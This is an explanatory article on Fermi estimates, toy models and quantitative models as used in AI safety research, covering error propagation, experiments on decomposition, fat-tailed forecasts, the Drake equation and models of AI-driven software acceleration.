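# Fermi estimation and first-principles modelling in AI safety research training

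## What Fermi estimates, toy models and quantitative models are

A Fermi estimate is a rough calculation of an unknown quantity, good to within about a factor of ten, made by breaking the quantity into parts that are easier to guess. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, and the standard example is his estimate of the size of the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. People training for research in AI safety, the field that works on preventing serious harm from advanced AI, now learn to make such estimates, build toy models, and question larger quantitative models of how AI will develop.

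Fermi watched the Trinity explosion from a camp about ten miles away. The blast wave took about 40 seconds to arrive, and he dropped small pieces of paper from about six feet before, during and after it passed. There was no wind, so he could measure how far the blast moved the falling pieces, which was about two and a half metres. In *My Observations During the Explosion at Trinity on July 16, 1945*, Fermi wrote that he estimated this to correspond to the blast from ten thousand tons of TNT.

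*Revising Trinity* (Hutterer, 2022) gives the test's official yield as 18.6 kilotons in 1945 and 21 from 1963, and reports a 2021 Los Alamos reassessment of 24.8 ± 2. The National Security Archive still treats 21 as the official number. Fermi's estimate was therefore low by a factor of two to two and a half. It was useful at the time because the project's scientists had predicted anything from under 1 kiloton to 45.

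Fermi never explained how he got from metres to kilotons. *Fermi at Trinity* (Katz, 2021) reconstructs a possible calculation. A shift of 2.5 metres, in a pressure pulse about 500 metres thick, implies that the air moved at up to 3.4 metres per second. If it reached that speed all round a hemisphere 16 kilometres in radius, the passing wave carried the energy of about 1.5 kilotons of TNT. Wartime blast theory implied that roughly 15% of a bomb's energy would still be in the wave by then, which puts the total at about 10 kilotons (1.5 divided by 0.15). Only the shift and the distance came from observation, so Fermi had to supply the rest from theory. Splitting a quantity into factors, estimating each one separately and multiplying the estimates is called decomposition. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

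### One question, three tools

Suppose we want to know how fast AI research would go if AI systems did it. A Fermi estimate can start by counting the workers. In October 2025 the research institute Epoch AI, in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, compared the number of tokens (fragments of words) that GPT-5 produced in a day with the number a person gets through in a working day. OpenAI had enough chips for about 10^25 arithmetic operations a day, and each token took between 100 and 600 billion operations, which gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A second estimate, based on the number of messages ChatGPT sends, gave about 20 trillion.

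Converting tokens into human workers was harder. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, and dividing the daily token output by that figure gives about 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, and at that rate the same output equals only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch combined the two approaches into a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

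The leading AI companies together employ something like 10,000 people, so 7 million would be 700 times the present staff. Epoch AI does not claim that research would speed up in proportion, which would reduce a year's work to about half a day. It counts workers only for the tasks that AI can already do, and current systems cannot do everything a researcher does. The count also doesn't show whether 700 times the staff would produce 700 times the progress.

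Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, define toy models as highly idealised and extremely simple, and argue that their purpose is understanding. In practice, the modeller keeps only the few quantities that seem likely to determine the answer. Two terms need defining first. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute.

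The simplest model in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, follows one stock, algorithmic efficiency, written A. When A doubles, half the training compute is enough for the same result. Everything then turns on one number, an elasticity: the percentage by which the pace of new improvements rises when A rises by 1%, with human labour and computing power held fixed. Call it E. If E stays constant, the growth rate of A is

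growth rate = k × A^(E − 1)

where k is a constant. With E at 0.5, the growth rate halves each time A quadruples, and progress fizzles out. With E at 1.5 it doubles each time A quadruples, and progress feeds on itself. At exactly 1, growth stays steady.

E is the sum of two effects. The first is that past discoveries can make the next ones harder or easier to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors they have become harder to find, and this effect alone contributes well under 1 to E. The second is that better algorithms make AI models more capable, and those models then contribute more to research. In the toy model, machines that can design better machines lead to an explosion only if the second effect outweighs the growing difficulty of discovery. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) weighs the same two effects, and in its minimal model a higher starting level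 of research productivity speeds up progress without changing whether it is self-amplifying. Seven million digital workers could therefore make research extremely fast for a while, even as its pace declined.

An explicit quantitative model has stated variables, numerical inputs and a computed output, and modellers usually run it many times over ranges of inputs. A toy model turns into a small one as soon as somebody puts numbers in. Cunningham and colleagues rewrite their condition as a product of three factors that must exceed 1:

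- the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which they put at 1, on the view that both roughly triple each year;
- the response of research effort to more capable AI, which nobody has measured well;
- the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, about 6.5 when they measure capability on an index that Epoch AI maintains.

The middle factor must then be at least 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The paper estimates the actual gain at around 9% since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of their own speed-up, and suggests that it is rising. On these numbers, the loop does not yet sustain itself.

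Sensitivity analysis tests how firm this result is by changing one input or assumption at a time to see how far the output moves, which is easy to do by hand here. One of the estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues list has efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that estimate and keeping the other inputs the same lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so the same 9% now exceeds it. Faster growth in research effort raises the threshold again, and Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had risen a hundredfold in six months. The conclusion depends on inputs that outsiders can't determine precisely, and the authors call the calibration very rough.

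Larger models track many more quantities at once. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) links three modules. In the first, investment buys effective compute, the key input for training and running AI systems. The second converts that compute into the share of work tasks AI can do and the number of digital workers available to do them. The third computes the effect on the economy, and economic growth then feeds back into investment in AI. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, the model has more than forty parameters. A user can enter different values and see how the whole path of growth changes, which neither the worker count nor the single elasticity allows. However, hardly anyone can check such a model in their head.

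All of these count here as first-principles models because their makers derive them from basic quantities and assumed mechanisms rather than fitting them to past cases of what they predict. There are no past cases of AI systems taking over AI research, so a model of that can't be fitted to them.

### From physics classrooms to AI safety

Physics teachers use "Fermi problems" to build a feel for scale. According to ComPADRE, an online library for physics teaching, a student who knows the approximate size of each effect can tell which ones are worth calculating carefully. A University of Illinois physics lecture includes the standard example, estimating the number of piano tuners in Chicago, and advice on making estimates in research.

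Fermi estimation reached AI safety largely through the rationalist community, a loose movement devoted to better reasoning that gathered around the website LessWrong. The usual reference point is *Fermi Estimates* (Muehlhauser, 2013), an April 2013 guide by Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the earliest AI safety organisations. Muehlhauser tells readers to round numbers freely, split the problem up, bound each part with a low and a high guess, and compare the result with something familiar. He argues that an error of a factor of ten is tolerable because an answer that accurate is often enough to make a decision.

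Most of the guide consists of four estimates that he made before looking up the answers. He put them in because he suspected that the experts who write books on the subject often adjust their examples afterwards. Three of the four show the ordinary run of results:

| Quantity | Estimate | Figure he then found |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in passenger-jet crashes over 20 years | 6,000 | about 14,600 |
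| New York State's yearly spending on schools | $50 billion | about $53 billion |
| Plays of one rock song on the music site last.fm | 250,000 | about 2 million |

The remaining one, new cars sold each year in the United States, is the most instructive because he tried it twice. He first multiplied guesses for cars per dealer, dealers per town, towns per county and the number of counties, and got just over a billion cars a year for a country of 300 million people. He then worked down from the population and got 5 million, close to the 5.5 million he later found. The first estimate was wrong mainly because he guessed that an average county has 300 towns of at least 10,000 people. With his guess of 2,500 counties, that implies a population of at least 7.5 billion. He rejected the answer because it was absurd, which a reader with no sense of how many cars Americans buy could not have done.

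Muehlhauser lists three ways an estimate can fail: a bad guess about one part, a wrong model of the problem, and output that does not grow in proportion to input. His example of the third is motorcycles on a highway. Thirty of them carry thirty people at 60 miles an hour, but ten thousand cause a traffic jam. The same objection applies to inferring 700 times the progress from 700 times the researchers. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, part of Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* series, that the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and recombining the work of millions of virtual researchers could cap progress, and that models of an intelligence explosion omit this factor.

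Buehrle (2016), in *Workout*, later set the guide as reading for a course in physics, the field where the habit began. On the rationalist side, *Introduction to Fermi estimates* (2022) is a set of notes from a summer-camp class that prepared students for an estimation tournament. AI safety fellowships and courses now teach similar skills.

### Why the field relies on rough numbers

Many questions in AI safety are about events that have not happened. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, and the word can also mean the speed of that change. Researchers have no past cases of either event to consult. In October 2026, Epoch AI's answer to whether AI can automate AI research was still "Not yet".

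The available data are limited. When Cunningham and colleagues reviewed the inputs their model needs, they found no figures for what AI companies spend on running AI systems to do research. Estimates of training compute since 2024 were uncertain, and an attempt to measure how far extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power had been inconclusive. Companies hold much of this information but do not publish it.

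Yet researchers have to choose what to work on now. A research agenda is a programme of work together with the claim that its success would reduce a risk from AI, and that claim nearly always rests on quantities of this sort. Someone who expects dangerous systems in four years has little reason to choose an agenda that needs ten. An agenda that relies on people checking the work of AI systems over many months depends on a fairly slow takeoff. A researcher who declines to put numbers on these things still acts on some view of them. *Fermi Calculation Examples*, an online collection of such estimates, recommends the method most for areas like this one, where data are unavailable. The estimates often need less precision than one might expect. If a plan seems to need a thousand times more of something than anybody can supply, it is still infeasible when that figure is off by a factor of ten.

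### The worry about false authority

One objection to these methods is that putting a number on a guess can make it seem more reliable than it is. The claim that AI companies could field "7 million" digital workers sounds more like a measurement than the claim that they could field "a great many", even when the ends of the interval differ by a factor of 750. The choice of decomposition can also matter as much as any input. Dividing OpenAI's daily computing power by the 10^15 operations a second that some researchers attribute to the human brain gives about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI says this is around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, though the gap between its rounded figures is nearer 70 times. Either way, two reasonable-looking calculations of the same quantity differ by far more than the factor of ten allowed for in a Fermi estimate.

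More elaborate computation does not guarantee a better estimate. Katz found that a numerical calculation from Los Alamos, run on early IBM machines, put the share of the bomb's energy left in the distant blast wave at only about 1.6%. If Fermi had used that figure instead of the simpler theory, he would have estimated the bomb's yield at 90 kilotons, which Katz calls impossible.

The Trinity story also makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Fermi had a measurement, blast theory to interpret it, and colleagues whose own analysis soon gave an independent figure. Someone estimating how fast automated AI research would go has at best a weak version of each, and may be able to check the estimate only after the decisions it was supposed to inform.

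Defenders of explicit numbers can accept most of this. A researcher who leaves the guess unstated knows no more, and gives critics nothing to correct. Someone who doubts the 7 million can say which step is wrong, perhaps the exchange rate between GPT-5's tokens and human thought, and work out how a better value would change the total. This seems a good reason to write the calculation down, but a weaker reason to quote the result, because most people who repeat a figure like 7 million will not repeat the interval or the exchange rate behind it.

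## How an estimate is built, and when it beats a guess

Suppose an outsider wants to know how much training compute a company used for its newest model, but the company has published nothing. Few people could guess the answer, a 27-digit number, but many have some idea how many chips such a company owns or how long a training run lasts. A Fermi estimate uses that knowledge to produce a figure. The estimator defines the quantity, splits it into parts, sets a lower and upper bound for each part, takes the geometric mean of each pair of bounds, multiplies the means, and then checks the result by a second method.

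### One training run, step by step

The definition needs care because loose wording can refer to quantities of very different sizes. "The compute behind a model" might cover only the final training run, or also the failed runs and small experiments before it. Here it means only the final run.

The total number of operations is the number of chips, times the operations each could perform per second at full speed, times the fraction of full speed that the run achieves (its utilisation), times the run's length in seconds. Sometimes a part is too hard to guess directly, and it helps to estimate it from other quantities. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *The Art of Approximation in Science and Engineering* (2008) estimate American oil imports from the number of cars and how far they drive. This requires the size of a barrel, which can be inferred from two prices. A barrel of oil costs about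 $100 and a gallon of gasoline about $2.50, so a barrel must hold roughly 40 gallons.

The next step is to choose a low and a high value for each part, such that the truth probably lies between them. These are hypothetical:

| Part | Low | High | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 50,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Operations per second per chip | 5 × 10^14 | 2 × 10^15 | 10^15 |
| Utilisation | 17.5% | 70% | 35% |
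| Length of run | 45 days | 180 days | 90 days |

The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. A review in the online mathematics magazine Plus explains why the ordinary average is a poor estimate, using the number of clowns who would fit in a Volkswagen Beetle. If the answer lies between 1 and 100, the average is about 50, which is fifty times the low bound but only half the high one. The geometric mean is 10, a factor of ten from each bound.

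Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. Multiplying gives 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.8 million, or about 2.7 × 10^26 operations.

The check uses a common rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token of training text. A model with 10^12 parameters and 4 × 10^13 tokens would need 6 × 10^12 × 4 × 10^13, or 2.4 × 10^26, operations. The two routes share no inputs, so a mistake about the chips can't affect both. Their results agree to within 15%, much closer than real estimates with such loose inputs usually are.

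A second estimate of the same quantity can be less accurate than the first. In *Introduction to Fermi estimates*, Nuño Sempere estimated how many people in the United Kingdom had covid in August 2022. He first guessed that 0.1% to 5% of the population had it, which gave 67,000 to 3.4 million people. To check this, he worked back from daily deaths, guessing the share of deaths that the authorities recorded, the fatality rate and the length of an infection, and got 30,000 to 680,000. A national random survey put the figure at 1.3 million, which is within his first range but above the second. Keeping only the overlap of the two ranges would have ruled it out.

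### How the errors combine

Errors in an estimate like this are easiest to handle as ratios. A log error measures error this way, so an estimate that is double the true value counts as equally wrong as one that is half of it. Doublings are a convenient unit for log errors. A factor of 2 is one doubling, a factor of 4 is two, and a factor of 10 is about 3.3.

When we multiply the parts, their log errors add. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and some too low, and they partly cancel. As *The statistical basis of Fermi estimates* sets out, the variances (squared spreads) of the logarithms add, so the combined log error is the square root of the sum of the squares:

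combined log error = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²)

Each part of the training run has bounds at half and twice its central value. If those bounds are one standard deviation (one doubling) from the centre, the true value falls between them about two times in three. With four such parts, the combined standard deviation is √4 = 2 doublings, so the estimate is uncertain by a factor of 4 in either direction, from about 7 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^27.

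Multiplying the four low values together, and then the four high values, would have given a range extending a factor of 16 in each direction. Giving What We Can's *Making practical estimates in cases of large uncertainty* explains that this range is too wide because every part would have to be extreme in the same direction at once, which seldom happens when the errors are independent.

Often they are not. An outsider who overrates the company's ambition will probably guess too many chips and too long a run. Correlation measures this tendency on a scale where 0 means that the errors have no linear relationship and 1 that they move in lockstep. For n parts with the same log error e and a correlation r between every pair,

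combined log error = e × √(n + n(n − 1)r)

If the errors in the four parts have a correlation of 0.5, the combined error is √10, or about 3.2 doublings, and the factor of 4 becomes about 9. At a correlation of 1, nothing cancels and the factor is 16. A consistent bias doesn't cancel either, however small. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, point out that multiplying two parts that are each 20% too high gives a result 44% too high, and with four such parts the result would be more than double what it should be.

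The errors are squared before they are added, so the most uncertain part contributes most to the total. If the number of chips were uncertain by a factor of 10 and the other three parts still by a factor of 2, the combined uncertainty would be a factor of about 13. Learning the other three parts exactly would only reduce that to 10, so research time is better spent on the number of chips.

The rule also implies that if parameters and tokens are each uncertain by a factor of 2, the two routes should typically differ by a factor of about 5. A gap of that size is expected, but a hundredfold gap probably means there is a mistake in one of them.

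### The condition for beating a direct guess

All this only matters if the alternative is worse. Call the log error of a direct guess D. Decomposition beats the direct guess when

√(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) < D

An estimate with n independent parts of equal difficulty beats a direct guess only if the error in each part is smaller than D/√n, where D is the error of the direct guess, measured in doublings. With four parts, each error must be less than half of D. An outsider whose direct guess at the training compute would typically miss by a factor of 10 gains a lot from an estimate good to a factor of 4, but very little from one good to a factor of 9. Someone who follows training runs for a living and can guess the total to within a factor of 3 should use that guess.

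Each further split also adds a term to the sum. Replacing "number of chips" with "number of data centres × chips per data centre" helps only if those two together are less uncertain than the total. The estimation tutorial that Plus reviewed rightly tells readers to try guessing the answer first and to break the question up only if they can't.

Sempere sketches a proof that decomposition generally beats a direct guess. He assumes that guesses are independent and lognormal (their logarithms follow a bell curve) and that they centre on the truth. If the logarithm of each part has mean m and standard deviation s, the logarithm of the product of n parts has mean n × m and standard deviation √n × s. The ratio of standard deviation to mean is then s/(m√n), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. So if a person's error, measured by that ratio, is about the same for every quantity they guess, splitting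 the problem into pieces gives a smaller error than guessing the answer directly.

Sempere's argument has a gap because the ratio he uses, standard deviation divided by mean, depends on the unit of measurement when it is applied to logarithms. He defends the ratio, known as the coefficient of variation, on the grounds that it doesn't depend on the unit. That is true of ordinary numbers, because going from metres to centimetres multiplies the standard deviation and the mean by 100. With logarithms, a change of unit adds a constant to the mean and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. If someone puts a distance at 100 metres, give or take a factor of 2, its base-10 logarithm has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so the ratio is 0.15. In millimetres the mean is 5 and the ratio falls to 0.06. In units of 100 metres the mean is 0 and the ratio is infinite. The guess is equally good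 in all three cases, because its accuracy depends only on the standard deviation. For the product, the standard deviation is √n × s, which grows with every part.

The argument would work if people's errors in guessing an exponent grew in proportion to the exponent. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes explicitly assume this. In their model, someone who directly guesses a quantity whose true value is 10^12 will say either 10^8 or 10^16, off by a third of the exponent. If the quantity is instead split into 16 equal factors, each about 5.6, the person guesses each one as roughly 3 or 10 with equal probability. The typical error of the product is then one order of magnitude instead of four, and about four attempts in five are within a factor of 10 of the truth.

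This assumption also depends on the unit. MacGregor and Armstrong mention the distance from New York to San Francisco, which is a far larger number in inches than in miles but no more uncertain. Still, the assumption has some merit, because people think about most quantities in customary units and do seem to lose their feel for very large numbers. Before decomposing the problem, the MIT lecturer would have put American oil imports at anywhere from 10^6 to 10^12 barrels a year. Afterwards, the lecturer would have been surprised by an error of more than a factor of 10. The estimate was 3 × 10^9, and the official figure for 2006 was 3.7 × 10^9. Only experiments can show whether other people's guesses behave like this.

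### What happened when people tried it

MacGregor and Armstrong expected decomposition to help only with quantities that are both very large and uncertain. They recruited 280 people through advertisements in the University of Oregon's daily newspaper and collected 1,078 estimates on ten problems. They randomly assigned participants either to guess the quantity directly or to work through a decomposition that the experimenters had prepared. The table gives the average factor (geometric mean) by which estimates were off, where 1 would be perfect.

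| Quantity | Direct guess | Decomposed |
|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Yearly Argentine immigrants to the US | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| US bank failures in a year | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Athletic shoes made per year | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
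| Men's trousers made per year | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| World wheat harvest in bushels | 45.7 | 6.9 |

The last six quantities are the large ones, with true values from 3.5 million to 4.2 billion. Decomposition reduced the error for five of them, and the gains for area, accidents and wheat were far too large to be due to chance. The paper's summary figure, "approximately a 20-fold improvement in accuracy", overstates the improvement because it comes from subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios is more appropriate and gives a median improvement of about fourfold.

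Decomposition failed badly on one of the four small quantities, Argentine immigration. Too much familiarity with the subject doesn't explain this, since participants rated their knowledge of it at 2.15 out of 10, slightly below their knowledge of the wheat harvest. The difference was in how hard the parts were to estimate. For six of the problems, MacGregor and Armstrong measured how much people disagreed about each part and about the whole. People agreed better on the parts for wheat, the coin and the presidents, and decomposition helped with the first two but made little difference to the presidents. Decomposition made the estimates worse for immigration, bank failures and *TV Guide*, where people agreed no better on the parts than on the whole. These results roughly fit the condition, though six problems is a small sample and agreement is only a proxy for accuracy. Some parts were surprisingly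 hard to estimate. In the immigration problem, the typical participant got the population of the United States wrong by a factor of two.

MacGregor and Armstrong found a similar pattern when they reanalysed earlier experiments. In six problems from a 1988 study, with large numbers on which people disagreed widely, direct guesses missed by a factor of 99 and decomposed estimates by a factor of 3. In five problems with smaller numbers and less disagreement, such as the number of physicians or marriages, direct guesses did better, missing by a factor of 1.8 compared with 2.3 for decomposed estimates. The reanalysis is weaker evidence than the new experiment because MacGregor and Armstrong already had the data when they decided how to separate the two kinds of problem.

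They also describe an error in a 1975 paper that Armstrong co-wrote. The paper said people had sent 66.5 billion cards to a Philadelphia radio station, when the correct figure was 66.5 million. Nobody caught the misprint in proofreading, and later papers repeated the figure without comment.

They advise first asking how well people think they know the quantity. If people don't know it well, they suggest having about 20 people guess, and considering decomposition when the higher guesses run to seven digits or more. The next step is to compare how widely people disagree about the whole with how widely they disagree about the parts and about the recombined result, and to keep the direct guess if the disagreement about the whole is smaller. Training compute is easily large enough to qualify, and people can look up or reason about the number of chips and days. Many other quantities in AI safety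 are also large enough, but people know the parts no better than the whole. For example, how strongly research effort responds to more capable AI is no better known than the speed of takeoff it is supposed to help predict.

The experiment gave participants sensible decompositions to fill in, so it did not test whether people can come up with one themselves, which matters for teaching.

*Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, a preprint by Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026), reports three studies in Argentina in which participants had to find their own ways to break questions down, mostly in groups. They answered eight general-knowledge questions alone, discussed four of them in a chatroom, and then answered all eight again. One question was how many steps the staircase inside the Buenos Aires Obelisk has. One group reasoned that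 the monument is about as tall as a 20-storey building with perhaps 15 steps to a floor, which makes 300. They thought that was a little high and settled on 250. The true number is 206.

The first study had 500 participants in groups of four, who were given no instructions about method. Ten trained raters scored how much each conversation relied on decomposition. Groups with higher scores tended to have lower error, but the correlation was −0.20, so decomposition accounted for about 4% of the variation in accuracy. The correlation was −0.08 in a check that left out the conversations on which the raters disagreed most. Groups that decomposed had not been more accurate before they talked, so initial accuracy does not explain the correlation.

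The second study tested whether decomposing a problem causes groups to make better estimates. Its 240 participants watched a short video with instructions, which were to decompose the problem for half the groups and to share and combine their initial guesses for the other half. A decomposing group's answer beat 73% of its members' initial guesses, compared with 63% in the other groups. Researchers usually class a difference of this size, 0.26 standard deviations, as small, and it only just reached statistical significance.

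In the third study, all 160 participants were told to decompose the question, and half of them worked alone. Answers improved by 0.69 standard deviations after group discussion and by 0.28 after working alone. The study had no comparison group without the instruction, so the gain among people who worked alone could have come just from spending longer on the question.

The small effects in the Argentine studies are consistent with the large ones from Oregon. The true answers to the Argentine questions ranged from only 7 to 10,800, and even the population of South America was 373 because the question asked for it in millions. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also discarded answers far from the median for their question, as is common in this kind of research, whereas MacGregor and Armstrong saw decomposition help most with very large misses. The Argentine studies also show that decomposition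 can help a little with ordinary quantities, at least when several people work on them together.

The most likely reason groups gained more is that members corrected one another's intermediate steps. Phrases such as "too much" and "better" were much more common in group chats than in the notes of people working alone, and were associated with lower error afterwards. However, the analysis was exploratory, and in the second study such phrases were about as common in the groups that only combined guesses.

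### When single numbers mislead

The rule for combining errors describes typical errors, not the very large ones experts sometimes make. In *Wisdom or Madness* (2025), Roger Cooke examined 10,189 forecasts from 698 experts, all on questions whose answers later became known. He measured each error as a percentage of the true value and took a running average as he added forecasts. The average never settled, because however many forecasts he included, another error was large enough to move it.

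Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed. You can produce one by picking random numbers between 0 and 1 and dividing 1 by each. Most results are small, but occasionally a number very close to zero gives an enormous one, and the average jumps. *Fat Tails in Human Judgment* reports fat tails across 73 data sets with over 169,000 estimates and forecasts, so the problem extends beyond Cooke's panels.

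Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, concludes that analysts should ask experts for probability distributions and combine those instead of point forecasts, and that adding experts to a pool of point forecasts makes it worse. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2021), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, compared methods on 49 panels. When they averaged the experts' central forecasts, the mean error was 1,472 times the true value. When they combined the experts' full distributions and took the median, it was 3.8 times, and giving more weight to experts with a better record reduced it to 2.2. A single extreme forecast can shift an average by any amount, but it can shift the median of a combined distribution only a limited distance.

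Part of the gap comes from how error is measured. A forecast of a positive quantity can be too high by any percentage but too low by at most 100%, and ordinary averaging gives the high forecasts full weight. If three experts say 10, 100 and 10,000 and the truth is 100, their average is 3,370 and their geometric mean is 215. Working in log errors, as Fermi estimators do, would therefore reduce some of the error Cooke observed, but he maintains that no way of weighting and combining point forecasts is likely to do well with errors like these.

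Keeping the ranges matters for another reason, which applies even when one person makes the whole estimate. The geometric mean of two bounds is a middle value, with the truth as likely to lie above it as below, and that can be far from the average. A comment on *Making better estimates with scarce information*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the conversion for a lognormal quantity:

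mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. For the training run, uncertain by a factor of 4, the mean is 2.6 times the median. For a quantity uncertain by a factor of 100, it is about 40,000 times the median. Anyone who works with a single number has to choose between them, often without noticing.

The best-known case where this reversed a conclusion also involves Fermi. In 1950 he asked colleagues at Los Alamos why, if the galaxy has so many stars, we see no sign of other civilisations. Researchers usually make the puzzle precise with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to the number of years a detectable civilisation lasts. With middling values for each factor, it often predicts a galaxy full of civilisations, which makes the silence look paradoxical.

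Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox comes from using a single value for each uncertain factor. In their toy example, nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star produces a civilisation. Each factor is unknown, but equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then hold about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it holds none is 3.7 × 10^-44.

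In a Monte Carlo simulation, we draw each factor at random from its range, multiply the factors, calculate the probability of an empty galaxy, and repeat this many times. The galaxy comes out empty 21.45% of the time. The average number of civilisations is still 100, because the mean of a product of independent factors equals the product of their means. But a minority of draws with huge numbers of civilisations raise that average far above the median, which is only about 9. A few low factors are enough to push the number below one.

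Sandberg and colleagues gave each factor in the actual Drake equation a range that reflects current scientific knowledge. The mean was 27 million civilisations per galaxy, but the median was 0.32. There was a 52% probability that the expected number is below one, which roughly means that we are alone in the galaxy. The silence would be baffling only to someone who looked at the mean and ignored the rest of the distribution.

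A sceptic can object that the authors chose the ranges, and that one range largely determines the result. They let the rate at which life begins vary with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, because nobody knows how it began. Even with every other factor at its most optimistic published value, that uncertainty leaves a 41% chance that the expected number of civilisations in the galaxy is below one. However, the authors also ran a version that didn't rely on their own judgement about life's origin, drawing each factor at random from the values in earlier publications. The chance was then 30%, even though 64% of the totals in those publications were above 100. The probability depends heavily on the ranges, but an empty galaxy is plausible either way.

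The same reversal can happen with the training run. Suppose a regulation covers any run above 10^27 operations. The central estimate, 2.7 × 10^26, is well below that threshold, but with an uncertainty of a factor of 4, there is about a 17% chance that the run exceeds it. If the errors in the parts of the estimate have a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 28%. A reader given only the central estimate could conclude that the rule doesn't apply.

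The accuracy of these probabilities depends on the widths of the ranges, which people tend to make too narrow. MacGregor and Armstrong asked participants how likely their answer was to fall within 10% of the truth. Those who guessed directly said 39% on average and were right 11% of the time. Those who decomposed said 33% and were right 9% of the time, so decomposition made them a little less overconfident but did not bring more of their answers within 10% of the truth. Sempere, who has far more practice, estimated that the Chinese Communist Party had between 5 and 30 million members. The real figure is nearly 100 million, and he missed it mostly because his range for the share of Chinese people who belong to the party went no higher than 3%.

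## Toy models: finding the assumption that decides the question

A Fermi estimate gives the size of something, but some questions in AI safety are about direction, such as whether AI research would speed up or peter out once AI systems did it, or whether a machine would let people switch it off. A toy model suits these questions because the answer often flips at a threshold, which a few lines of algebra can locate. The modeller builds the simplest version that gives an answer, then varies its assumptions one at a time until the answer changes.

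### AI that improves AI software

Call the level of AI software A, measured by how much work a fixed stock of chips can do with it, and call research effort R. In Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, the starting point is an equation from the economics of innovation:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much the growth rate rises with more simultaneous research effort, and it is below 1 if researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. When β is 1, doubling A halves the growth rate that the same effort produces.

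Now let AI do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is less than β. This equation is the same as the one in Cunningham and colleagues' model, with the elasticity E equal to 1 + λ − β.

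Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long. If λ − β is 0.1, each doubling takes 93% as long as the last, and if it is −0.1, each takes 107% as long. In the first case, infinitely many doublings fit into about 15 times the length of the first one. Software can't become infinitely good, so the equation must fail before that point.

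The two cases, usually called "explosion" and "fizzle", differ less than those names suggest. A thousandfold improvement takes about ten doublings. If the first takes a month, all ten take seven and a half months in the accelerating case and fourteen in the decelerating case. Someone who has to prepare for a thousandfold improvement might care more about the length of the first doubling, which the threshold does not affect.

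*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) makes the same argument without exponents. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers, it takes the two researchers three months. If the one after that needs 18, it takes four researchers four and a half months, so progress is slowing. If instead each doubling needs only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the first still takes two months, but the second takes one and a half, and the total time for infinitely many doublings is eight months. The tipping point is where the number of papers needed exactly doubles each time.

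The model starts on the day when AI can do all the research and does not estimate when that day will come. A larger related model, Davidson's 2023 compute-centric takeoff model, also includes hardware and the period of partial automation before that day.

### Estimates of the ratio

Researchers usually report the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort, with the threshold at 1. They can estimate it from history because steady growth requires R^λ × A^(−β) to stay constant. λ times the growth rate of effort must then equal β times the growth rate of software, so the ratio is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. In Eth and Davidson's crudest example, the median family of algorithms became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which gives a ratio of about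 4.

| Field | Estimate of λ/β | Measure of research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Chess program Stockfish | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) | tests of proposed changes |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | authors publishing |
| Computer vision | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) | authors publishing |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | authors publishing |
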